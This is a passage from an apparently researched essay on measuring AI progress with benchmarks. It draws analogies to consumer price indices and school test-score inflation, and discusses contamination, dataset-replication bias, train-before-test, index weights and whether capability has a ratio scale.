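|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| cuda-convnet | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |

Recht and colleagues divided each drop into three parts: overfitting to the old pictures, a systematic difference between the two sets, and chance. Chance could account for only about a point either way. They could not separate the other two parts for a single program, so they compared many. Later programs came after more years of tuning on the old pictures, so if tuning had inflated scores, theirs should have dropped the most.

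The programs with the highest original accuracy lost the least on the new pictures, and the rankings hardly changed. On ImageNet, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each extra point on the original pictures corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to about 1.69 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that overfitting was an unlikely explanation. They acknowledged that their data could not rule out overfitting that accounted for a similar drop in every program's accuracy.

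The conclusion is less secure if the drops are measured in log-odds. AlexNet dates from 2012, before most of the tuning, so it can serve as a rough comparison group for PNASNet. PNASNet's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Subtracting AlexNet's drop from PNASNet's puts PNASNet's overfitting at −1.8 percentage points (10.7 − 12.5), but at about +0.12 in log-odds, because PNASNet's odds fell by a larger proportion. The estimate is close to zero on both scales, but its sign depends on which one is used.

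Recht and colleagues also described a simple model that shows when the equal-cost assumption would hold. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of skill minus difficulty, but here each picture has its own difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

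where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside Φ is the accuracy on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds. If the new set has a higher mean difficulty but the same spread, every program loses the same amount on this scale. If its difficulties are more spread out, the stronger programs lose more. A tester who relies on equal costs is therefore assuming that the new tasks are as varied in difficulty as the old ones. (Recht and colleagues offered the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation of their results.)

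The selection of the pictures turned out to matter a great deal. Online workers had looked at each candidate picture and marked whether it showed the object in its label. The share who marked it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
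| At least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The highest available | 93% | +2.1 points |

The published drop was measured on the first set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had made this set harder. It had seemed a fair match because the original pictures had an average frequency of 71%.

Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the frequencies were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. These coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips. Similarly, most pictures on Flickr were worse examples than those in ImageNet, but some got a high frequency by luck and were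 included because the pictures were matched on measured frequency.

In a simplified version of their model, the matched set is a mixture of pictures like ImageNet's and ordinary pictures from the pool. With ten workers per picture and their illustrative frequency distributions, 71% of the set would resemble ImageNet and 29% the pool. With 40 workers, 91% would resemble ImageNet. More workers reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

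Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. Correcting for this left 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop (±1.0) unexplained. The selection of pictures explains the other 8 points or so, about 70% of the drop. Overfitting may explain some of the remainder, but so may any other difference between the sets.

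The same bias can affect a twin test for language models if its makers match difficulty using a few noisy measurements. A tester would then mistake the twin's extra difficulty for contamination. This error affects rankings much less, since every model faces the same tasks, but a deflator depends on the size of the drop in scores.

People may be a poor comparison group for measuring difficulty, even though few have studied the test pictures. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people were about as accurate on the original pictures as on the new ones that the programs most often misclassified. Using human accuracy to measure difficulty would have set d near zero and attributed almost the whole drop to overfitting.

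### Finding leaked tasks one at a time

The methods so far compare results on whole test sets, but school testers also compare results on single questions. A question shows differential item functioning if it is easier for one group of test-takers than for another of the same overall ability. For example, a mathematics problem about baseball may be easier for American pupils than for equally able British ones. Testers mainly check for this to find unfair questions, but the same check could also find leaked ones.

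For a benchmark, the two groups would be models that could have seen the old tasks and models that couldn't. The tester first sorts the models by their scores on private tasks, then compares the groups within each band of ability. Suppose the results for one old task are:

| Ability on private tasks | Unexposed models that solve it | Exposed models that solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
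| High | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In both bands, the exposed models' odds are four times those of the unexposed models. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio, here 4. The task's difficulty cancels out because both groups attempted the same task.

The result depends on having clean tasks for measuring ability. In the notation of item response theory, the log-odds that an exposed model solves a task are θ − b + δ, where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and δ is the help from exposure. If every old task has a δ of 1 and the tester measures ability on those same tasks, the exposed models' estimated abilities will be 1 too high and every estimated δ will be zero. If most but not all of the tasks leaked, the clean ones would seem unusually hard for the exposed models. The method is good at finding a few leaked tasks among many clean ones, but it can't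 detect help that is spread evenly over a whole test.

An unusual result may also have a cause other than contamination. If newer models are better at geometry than older models with the same overall score, geometry tasks will stand out even if none of them leaked. The method also needs many test-takers in each group. School testers often have hundreds of pupils per group, but very few unexposed models are as strong as current ones.

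### Giving every model the same training first

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to equalise models' preparation for a test, instead of estimating its effect, by giving every model the same extra training on similar tasks just before the test. Developers often use what they know about popular tests when they train a model, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the training data or choosing the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

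They tried it on 56 base models, which are language models that have not had the later training that turns them into chat assistants. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. The extra training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or, for the mathematics test GSM8K, about 600,000 problems.

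| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before extra training | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining leads was statistically significant. The older models improved a lot with the extra training, and the newer ones much less.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether the method could undo an advantage they had created themselves. They trained copies of the older models on the same kinds of task, which put the copies ahead of the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then gave both groups the extra training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test. This is strong evidence that the method removes differences in preparation.

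The apparent gain in how well newer models used computing power nearly disappeared. AI could still have been improving, because the equation compares models with equal computing power and developers were also using more of it. The method also deals only with familiarity, so a model that has memorised the answers to particular test questions would still give them after the extra training.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks to test whether different benchmarks would rank the models more consistently. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order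 rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

A single underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 86% after it. This suggests that some apparent specialisation is unequal preparation, which would make it more reasonable to give each model a single capability number. These percentages may be somewhat too high because the researchers excluded six benchmarks with anomalies, such as too many models failing to improve with training. They also point out that the method measures a model's potential after adaptation, so someone who plans to use a model without adapting it needs its ordinary score.

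In practice, suitable training material is hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, showed that one model's score on a mathematics test could vary by more than 16 points with the choice of training data. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, to teach the model the format. The model then trains on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question several times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer. Changing the question used to teach the format changed the score by less than a point.

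Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter base model for mathematics and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. Before the practice, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterward, the lead almost vanished. One exception, a model trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

Practising on the test questions could also draw out answers that the base model had memorised. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by practising on one half of the questions and testing on the other, and the scores were nearly equal. But both halves had been public for the same length of time, so the check wouldn't reveal an earlier leak.

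Both approaches require the tester to train the model. Many companies don't allow that for their leading models, so both are hardest to apply to the models at the top of the Intelligence Index. The largest model in the study of 24 benchmarks had 14 billion parameters.

### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when American states and school districts began to judge schools by their test scores. Scores rose, and by 1988 nearly every state was reporting results above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Possible causes included outdated national averages and teaching to the test.

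Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that used one commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986 and another, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 they gave Test C again to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics results in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and each tenth is one month of schooling.

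| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C (old) | 4.25 | – | 3.83 |
| Test B (new) | – | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The district's own scores dropped sharply when the test changed, then recovered. The drop alone could not show whether the new test was harder or the pupils had lost the benefit of preparation. In 1990, pupils scored four months lower on the old test, Test C, than pupils had in 1986, so the recovery did not carry over to that test.

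Test C also had older national averages, which were easier to beat. Measured against averages from about the same time as Test B's, its 1990 result falls to 3.7, six months below that year's result on Test B. The 1987 result on Test B, when that test was new to the schools, was also 3.7. The official score rose by six months over those three years, while the results on unfamiliar tests stayed the same. This suggests little or no real gain, although grade equivalents from different tests are only roughly comparable.

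A second part of the study used a comparison group, as the worked example does. The researchers wrote an alternative to Test B that covered the same content in other formats, such as open-ended questions. They expected these formats to be harder, so they measured the difference in difficulty in two other districts. One had low stakes, and the other had high stakes but used a different test. After allowing for this difference, pupils in the original district still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading on the alternative test than on Test B.

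Pupils might also have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. The researchers therefore gave about 135 pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. The results were within one month of schooling or two percentile points of the official ones, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the gaps. The similar results also suggest that pupils had not simply memorised the official questions. Their preparation helped with any version of Test B but much less with other tests, just as training on half of MuSR helped Olmo 3 with the other half but not with a related test.

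The evidence was weaker in reading. Scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. Inflation varied greatly between schools, as contamination does between models. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored more than three years lower. Another five scored slightly higher on Test C.

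Critics have objected to how heavily others rely on the study. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence for score inflation is thin, and describes the study as a quasi-experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn over the political risk, but the secrecy prevents anyone from repeating the study. According to Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), the project had looked at several districts over four years, but the preliminary results covered only third-graders in one district. Changes in the pupil population are a less serious objection, because the share of minority pupils hardly changed on average.

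Kentucky provided a statewide test of the same idea. From 1992 it rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on a new state test. In a 1998 report for the research organisation RAND, Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the gains on that test with Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP scores did not rise. In mathematics, state scores rose between 1992 and 1996 by about 0.6 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.5 in eighth grade, roughly four times the gains on NAEP.

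Some of the difference may not be inflation, because the state test covered material that NAEP did not, and pupils may have learned it. But the two tests overlapped considerably, so it is hard to explain such a large difference this way. Low motivation on NAEP is a weaker explanation, because if pupils made little effort in both years, the effect on the gain largely cancels out.

NAEP works as an audit partly because it doesn't report scores for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. Private AI benchmarks hide their questions but usually publish every model's score, which gives developers a reason to train for similar tasks. A closer equivalent to NAEP would report only the average score for a group of models, but buyers would then need other evidence to choose between them.

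## Why benchmark tasks are not a fixed basket

In 1990, Koretz and colleagues learned a good deal by giving pupils a test that their district had dropped four years earlier. Few AI benchmarks would still be informative after four years, because they tend to saturate within one to three, according to Epoch AI. Goods in a price statistician's basket usually last longer, and they differ from benchmark tasks in other ways too. A price index relies on five assumptions:

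- The goods stay on sale from one period to the next.
- Their weights come from what people spend.
- Nobody chooses the goods because of how their prices are moving.
- Each good remains the same good.
- Something else, such as the buyer's standard of living, stays constant when the basket has to change.

None of these assumptions is quite true of prices either. Statisticians have spent about a century working out how much that matters, and some of their remedies also work for benchmarks.

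### Tasks wear out

The UK's statistical office, ONS (2026), removed 19 items from its consumer basket this year, about one in forty, and added 27, including houmous and dashboard cameras, for a new total of 760. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index changes much faster. In June 2026, the company gave 20% of the weight to GDPval-AA, 16% to Terminal-Bench 2.1, 14% to a customer-service test, 12% each to Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and the remaining 26% to other tests. By October, it had dropped or revised all of them except AA-Omniscience.

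Price indices and benchmark indices also drop items for different reasons. ONS dropped premium bottled lager because other drinks represented price movements well enough, and sheets of wrapping paper because price collectors had trouble pricing them. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond in September because the leading models had saturated them. Now that the index excludes these tests, a later model's score would not show if it were worse at GPQA's science questions.

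Goods also disappear for reasons connected with their prices, and a matched-model comparison misses those price changes. The IMF's *Item Substitution, Sample Space, and New Goods* illustrates how much such a comparison can leave out with a study of washing machines sold in the UK in 1998. Models on sale in both January and December made up just over 80% of January's spending but 48% of December's.

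The remedy was to choose a new sample every month and chain the results, which raised coverage of December's spending to about 98%. Frequent chaining works for washing machines because most models on sale one month are still on sale the next. It would work better for benchmarks if test-makers replaced a few tasks at a time instead of whole tests.

A link between old and new tasks rests on weaker evidence than a link between old and new goods. Suppose that in January an old item costs 11 and its replacement costs 16. The usual method treats the difference of 5 as the value of the better quality, which is reasonable if buyers can choose freely between the two at those prices. When a model scores 60 on an old test and 50 on its replacement, the tester treats the 10 points as added difficulty. But no buyer has compared the two tests, so there is no similar evidence that one is worth 10 points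 more than the other.

A new good has no price in the period before it went on sale. In theory, a statistician could use the price at which nobody would have bought it, but the IMF chapter calls estimating such prices impractical. Testers have an advantage here because they can give a task written in 2026 to a model from 2023, if someone still runs the model. But the old model often scores close to zero, where scores are least informative.

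### Weights from spending and weights from an editor

Housing and household services make up 31.4% of the UK basket and food and soft drinks 8.7%, because that is roughly how households divide their spending. ONS still has to judge which items should represent each area, but it bases the weights on what households spend, whereas the company that publishes the Intelligence Index sets the index's weights itself.

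The choice can decide which of two developers seems to be improving faster. Suppose each releases a new model, and a tester measures coding and work with documents:

| | Coding score | Documents score | Gain with coding at 70% | Gain with coding at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 40 → 60 | 50 → 52 | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| Developer Y | 40 → 46 | 50 → 64 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

X gained more than Y if coding has more than 46% of the weight, and less if coding has a smaller share. Both models are better than their predecessors at everything, so neither result is a mistake.

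Households face the same issue, since a pensioner and a student buy different things. The IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development* notes that an index used to raise pensions could take its weights from pensioners' spending. In practice, the difference seems small. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate on the consumer price index, found no compelling evidence that living costs rose faster for some groups than for others. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, but developers can concentrate on one kind of task, as X did with coding.

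Paid work is the closest equivalent to household spending that a benchmark could use for its weights. OpenAI's GDPval, on which GDPval-AA is based, takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Economic data therefore helped decide which occupations to include, but the public set has five tasks for each, so every occupation has the same weight regardless of its total wages.

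The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) has a price for each project, but its headline score also counts projects equally, so two models could tie at 2.1% even though the value of their work differed by half. Weighting projects by price would bring the score closer to a price index, but it would also make low scores erratic. A score of 2.1% represents only about five projects, so one expensive job could decide the comparison.

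Both benchmarks leave out work that nobody can deliver as a file, such as nursing, repairs and most of managing people. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that companies don't buy from freelancers. Neither covers unpaid uses, such as help with homework. Even a benchmark based on paid work can be part of an index whose editor chooses the weights. Artificial Analysis, for example, halved the weight of GDPval-AA in September and dropped it a month later.

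Spending weights would also shift as AI improved. If AI made translation almost free, spending on translation would shrink, and up-to-date weights would give the least weight to the work in which AI had advanced the most. An index that used weights from before the change would keep translation at its old share, as a Laspeyres index keeps the old basket, and would show a much larger gain.

### Choosing tasks because models fail them

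Test-makers have a good reason to look for tasks that current models find hard. *The Benchmark Ceiling* expresses it as a formula for how well a task separates the leading models:

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the task's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z is how far contamination or targeted training has made the task predictable, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function φ peaks when its argument is zero, so a task is most useful when its difficulty matches the leading models' capability.

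If a test-maker fills every new version of a benchmark with tasks that the best model solves about half the time, the leading score at launch will always be about 50, however much models have improved. Progress can then be measured only through the links between versions.

Selecting tasks because a model failed them can also distort those links. Suppose models F and G are equally capable and each solves 200 of 400 candidate tasks, with no tendency to solve the same ones. If the test-maker keeps only the 200 tasks that F failed, F scores 0% and G scores about 50%. Real models' successes overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but a tester who used F as the frozen model would still overestimate how much harder the new test was. F may also have failed some tasks by chance, and would then solve a few of them on a second attempt without having improved.

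Shoppers also switch between goods when prices change, and the Boskin Commission estimated that ignoring this added about 0.4 percentage points a year to measured US inflation. Fisher's formula corrects for the switching, but it can't correct a benchmark in the same way because it uses the old model's score on the new tasks. If the test-maker picked those tasks because the old model failed them, that score is too low and the formula overstates the newer model's gain.

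### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, published on a forum in 2026, offers another explanation for why newer models seem to progress faster. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are built to do well. Adding these tests to an index shifts its single scale of capability towards the newer models' strengths.

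Suppose models improve by a constant 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 7 points a year. If new tests then raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 13 points a year, even though neither ability is improving any faster.

The essay's main evidence is the slopes that Epoch AI's calculation fits to the benchmarks. If the scale had tilted, newer benchmarks should have steeper slopes, because they would measure the abilities in which newer models differ most. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 do have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without regularisation, which pulls the slopes towards zero to keep the estimates stable.

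Steeper slopes also have a more ordinary explanation. A benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard has a steep slope, since a model that can solve one of them can soon solve most of them. The index already treats the same rise in score as a smaller capability gain on a steep benchmark. If 2 is the right ratio and the published index uses 1.5, recent gains might be overstated by about a third compared with earlier ones. By this rough calculation, a speed-up of 90% would shrink to about 40%. A tilted scale could account for more of the speed-up than that, but the slopes alone don't show how much. The essay's author calls the evidence "far from conclusive" and did not try refitting the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks.

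Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up in four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and results on WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months of results, then added more data and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

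Progress sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, a separate straight line for reasoning models fitted best, starting higher than the line for other models and rising two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line for all the models fitted best.

These checks are good evidence that the rise in the published numbers was not an artefact of release dates or of one choice of curve, but weaker evidence against a change in the basket. Only one of the main benchmarks in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, and according to the forum essay its slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the later ones. METR's measure is stronger evidence, because it uses the same collection of tasks for every model. But according to the essay, this collection combines very short tasks with longer ones, and progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered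 the short ones.

WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures that comes from a single benchmark, and the only one on which progress didn't speed up. This fits both the essay's account and Epoch AI's suggestion that developers had not trained for the benchmark's conditions, which allow a model five attempts and no outside tools. There is only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

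The earlier pace is uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later, at 130. Even if GPT-4's score were 121, the best score would have risen by only about 7 points a year over that period, compared with 14 a year for reasoning models. A real speed-up in mathematics and coding therefore seems likely, but its size depends on which tasks are in the basket. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check automatically.

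A better test would run models from the whole period on one large set of tasks covering many subjects and levels of difficulty. If scores still rose faster among the newer models on each kind of task, a change in the mix of tasks couldn't be the reason.

### The same name on a different test

Even when a test stays in an index, the way it is scored may change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer key of AA-LCR, a test of reading long documents, and gave its grading model new instructions. GDPval-AA had switched in June to a rotating panel of AI judges, so a change in a model's rating could then result from a difference in either its work or the judges.

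If price collectors wrongly treat a new item as equivalent to an old one, the index records the difference in quality as a change in price. According to the IMF chapter, this biases the index when the differences are mostly in the same direction. Benchmark repairs probably do mostly raise scores, since many of them stop correct work from failing, as happened when SciCode's time limit rose. Without an adjustment, the repairs would count as capability gains for later models.

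The Boskin Commission quotes Jack Triplett, a price expert, who argued that the whole transaction matters, not just the physical product. Buying a loaf at a shop with long queues is slightly different from buying the same loaf at a shop with none. By the same reasoning, answering a programming question with a calculator and five minutes is a different task from answering it with neither.

Reasoning effort is harder to hold constant, because developers define the settings. ONS has a similar difficulty with computer games, whose prices fall as they age. It therefore tracks whichever game holds a given position in the bestseller chart, even though the price jumps when the chart changes. "Maximum effort" is similarly the highest setting a developer offers, and the amount of reasoning it represents is not fixed. In June, at the settings Artificial Analysis highlighted, the time per task ranged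 from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This assumption is the easiest of the five to repair. The questions are the same before and after the change, so a tester can run a few frozen models under both sets of conditions and publish the difference. The repair is less reliable when a benchmark keeps its name but has an entirely new set of tasks. The Intelligence Index used three editions of Terminal-Bench between May and September. A US National Academies panel found the term "new good" imprecise, and "new test" is no more precise.

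### What could stay constant?

In 1924 the economist Alexander Konüs, who worked at a research institute in Moscow, proposed a price index that doesn't need a fixed basket. It holds the buyer's satisfaction constant instead:

cost-of-living index = C(u, p₁) ÷ C(u, p₀)

C is the least the buyer must spend to reach satisfaction u, first at the old prices p₀ and then at the new prices p₁.

Suppose the household that spent 200 on 50 loaves and 10 cinema tickets would be equally happy with any combination in which the number of loaves times the number of tickets is 500. When the price of a loaf rises from 2 to 3, the household can stay just as satisfied by buying about 41 loaves and 12 tickets for about 245. Its cost of living has risen by 22%, compared with 25% by the Laspeyres index.

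The closest equivalent for a benchmark would hold capability constant:

test deflator = S(c, T₁) ÷ S(c, T₀)

S is the score of a model with capability c on the old test T₀ or the new test T₁. Running the same frozen model on both tests gives the ratio of the two scores directly. The ratio may depend on which model the tester uses, but that alone does not invalidate the method, since Konüs's index can also differ between a rich household and a poor one.

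Two models can be equally capable overall and have different strengths. A household can decide how many cinema tickets make up for a loaf of bread, and its purchases are evidence of that decision. Nothing about a model determines how much coding skill makes up for a lack of skill with documents, so somebody else has to decide, and a law firm and a software company would decide differently. Each could have its own deflator, just as pensioners could have their own price index, but neither deflator would measure general capability.

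Medical treatments change so much that a basket of hospital services soon goes out of date. A price index could instead hold constant the benefit to patients, such as a longer life, which is worth having whatever the treatment. The Boskin Commission describes a study of heart-attack care by David Cutler and colleagues, in which an ordinary index of treatment prices rose by 3.3% a year between 1983 and 1994. When the researchers allowed for the extra years that patients lived, the index fell by 1.1% a year.

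Some AI tasks have outcomes that can be checked regardless of the software or method used. For example, a company's accounts either balance or they don't. A tester could track the share of such jobs that models complete as the details of the work change. This would work for jobs whose purpose stays the same, but not for a set of graduate-level science questions, whose only outcome is a score.

### How far a flawed basket is good enough

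The best reply to all these objections is the Boskin Commission's finding that the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. New products and changes in quality accounted for 0.6 points, shoppers switching between goods for 0.4, and their move to cheaper shops for 0.1. Yet the commission called the index the best measure available, and governments kept using it.

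Some economists thought that US statisticians might be exaggerating quality improvements by as much as the commission thought they were understating them, according to The New York Review of Books. Brookings reported that a later estimate by Brent Moulton, a former senior official at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, put the remaining bias at about 0.85 points a year. An index can therefore be useful for decades even while experts disagree about its errors.

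A steady error does little harm to comparisons over time. If a price index always overstates inflation by one point, a measured rise from 3% to 5% is really a rise from 2% to 4%, and the two-point change is still correct. Comparisons of benchmark scores could hold up in the same way if the basket of tasks changed at a steady pace. But according to the forum essay, the basket changed unusually fast in 2024, and an error that grew then would look like faster AI progress.

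The errors in benchmark links are also much larger. A bias of 1.1 points a year adds up to about 14% over twelve years. For the Intelligence Index, using Claude Fable 5 instead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro as the frozen model changes the deflator by about 60% over one summer's revisions. Two models of similar strength would give closer deflators, so the reply is stronger for comparisons between similar models over a few months, but very weak for estimates of the gain since 2023.

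The commission could estimate a total because it had a standard to measure against, the cost of staying equally well off. It divided consumer spending into 27 categories, looked for evidence on each, such as prices in old mail-order catalogues, and weighted the results by spending. A benchmark audit could similarly check each component against twin tests and frozen models. But to add up the results, the auditors would need weights, and they would have to say what they meant to hold constant.

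## Whether capability has a scale that can be divided

Even if the auditors agreed on tasks and weights, they would still have to decide what kind of scale capability has. Dividing 300 by a price index of 1.20 makes sense because money has a unit of constant size and a true zero. Researchers disagree about whether capability has either.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. Any relabelling that keeps the order, such as 1, 10 and 1,000 for the first three places, carries the same information.

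An interval scale also gives the relative size of gaps. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit. But the zero is a convention, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68° and 50°.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so only its unit is arbitrary. If one sum of money is twice another in dollars, it is also twice the other in euros.

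Dividing scores by a deflator requires a ratio scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 19% higher than GPT-4's 126. On the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, the same models scored 2.65 and 1.60, a difference of 66%. Neither percentage is meaningful, and Epoch AI warns that an absolute value on its index is meaningless by itself.

On an interval scale, a tester can subtract the correction instead of dividing by it, as the Epoch index does with difficulty. The subtraction is valid if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale.

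### Counting failures instead of successes

Fisher's formula put model B's real gain over model A at 43%. The formula also applies to failures, since the overall failure rate is the sum of each task's share times its failure rate.

| B's result ÷ A's result | Old mix | New mix | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 65 ÷ 50 = 1.30 | 50 ÷ 32 = 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Failures | 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70 | 50 ÷ 68 = 0.74 | 0.72 |
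| Odds of success | 1.86 ÷ 1.00 = 1.86 | 1.00 ÷ 0.47 = 2.13 | 1.99 |

B succeeds 43% more often and fails 28% less often, and its odds of success have roughly doubled. The index computed from failures also passes the factor-reversal test, because its mix index is 1.39 and 1.39 × 0.72 = 1.00. The formula gives no reason to prefer one of these figures over the others. Price statisticians don't have this problem, because a household's spending has no upper limit and they don't count the goods it didn't buy.

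Whether we compare successes or failures can change which developer seems to have improved more. Suppose one developer's score rises from 90 to 95 and another's from 50 to 60. The second improved more if we count successes, which rose by 20% against the first's 6%, but the first improved more if we count failures, which fell by 50% against the second's 20%. The right measure may depend on the purpose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the forum essay that questioned the 2024 speed-up, suggests that failures are what matter for an autopilot, while even a low success rate could be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

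Counting failures instead of successes can reverse which model comes out ahead. Model C, which was worse than A at easy tasks and better at hard ones, came out 0.5% ahead by successes. Its failures were 52.5 against A's 50 on the old mix and 66 against A's 68 on the new one. These give a Fisher figure of 1.01, which means C fails slightly more often than A.

Comparing models by their odds gives consistent results whether we count successes or failures, because the odds of failing are the reciprocal of the odds of succeeding. This symmetry is a good reason to prefer odds, but it doesn't make them the measure of capability, because the probit scale has the same symmetry and spaces the models differently.

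### Where an IRT scale gets its spacing

Item response theory estimates capability from many tests at once and puts it on a scale with no ceiling, but the essay argues that the gaps on this scale come mostly from the method's assumptions.

The method needs a curve to convert scores into distances. On the standard S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, rises from 27% to 50% and from 50% to 73% are each one unit of capability, but a rise from 73% to 96% is 2.2 units. On a straight line, all three rises are equal. The two fit the data about equally well. According to the essay, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve.

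Data can sometimes show which curve best converts a gap in ability into a chance of success. Chess rating administrators replaced one such curve with another because weaker players were winning more often than the first predicted. The two curves differed mainly in the rate of upsets they predicted, and enough chess games are played to measure that rate. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to choose between curves in this way.

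The essay describes this as a minor problem, because any reasonable curve gives a similar broad picture. Its larger objection is to the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. If that curve is the standard one, then within each benchmark, going from 20% to 33% must take the same gain in capability as going from 80% to 89%, since both double the odds. A benchmark made up of very easy and very hard tasks probably wouldn't follow that rule, because its scores would rise, level off near the middle and then rise again.

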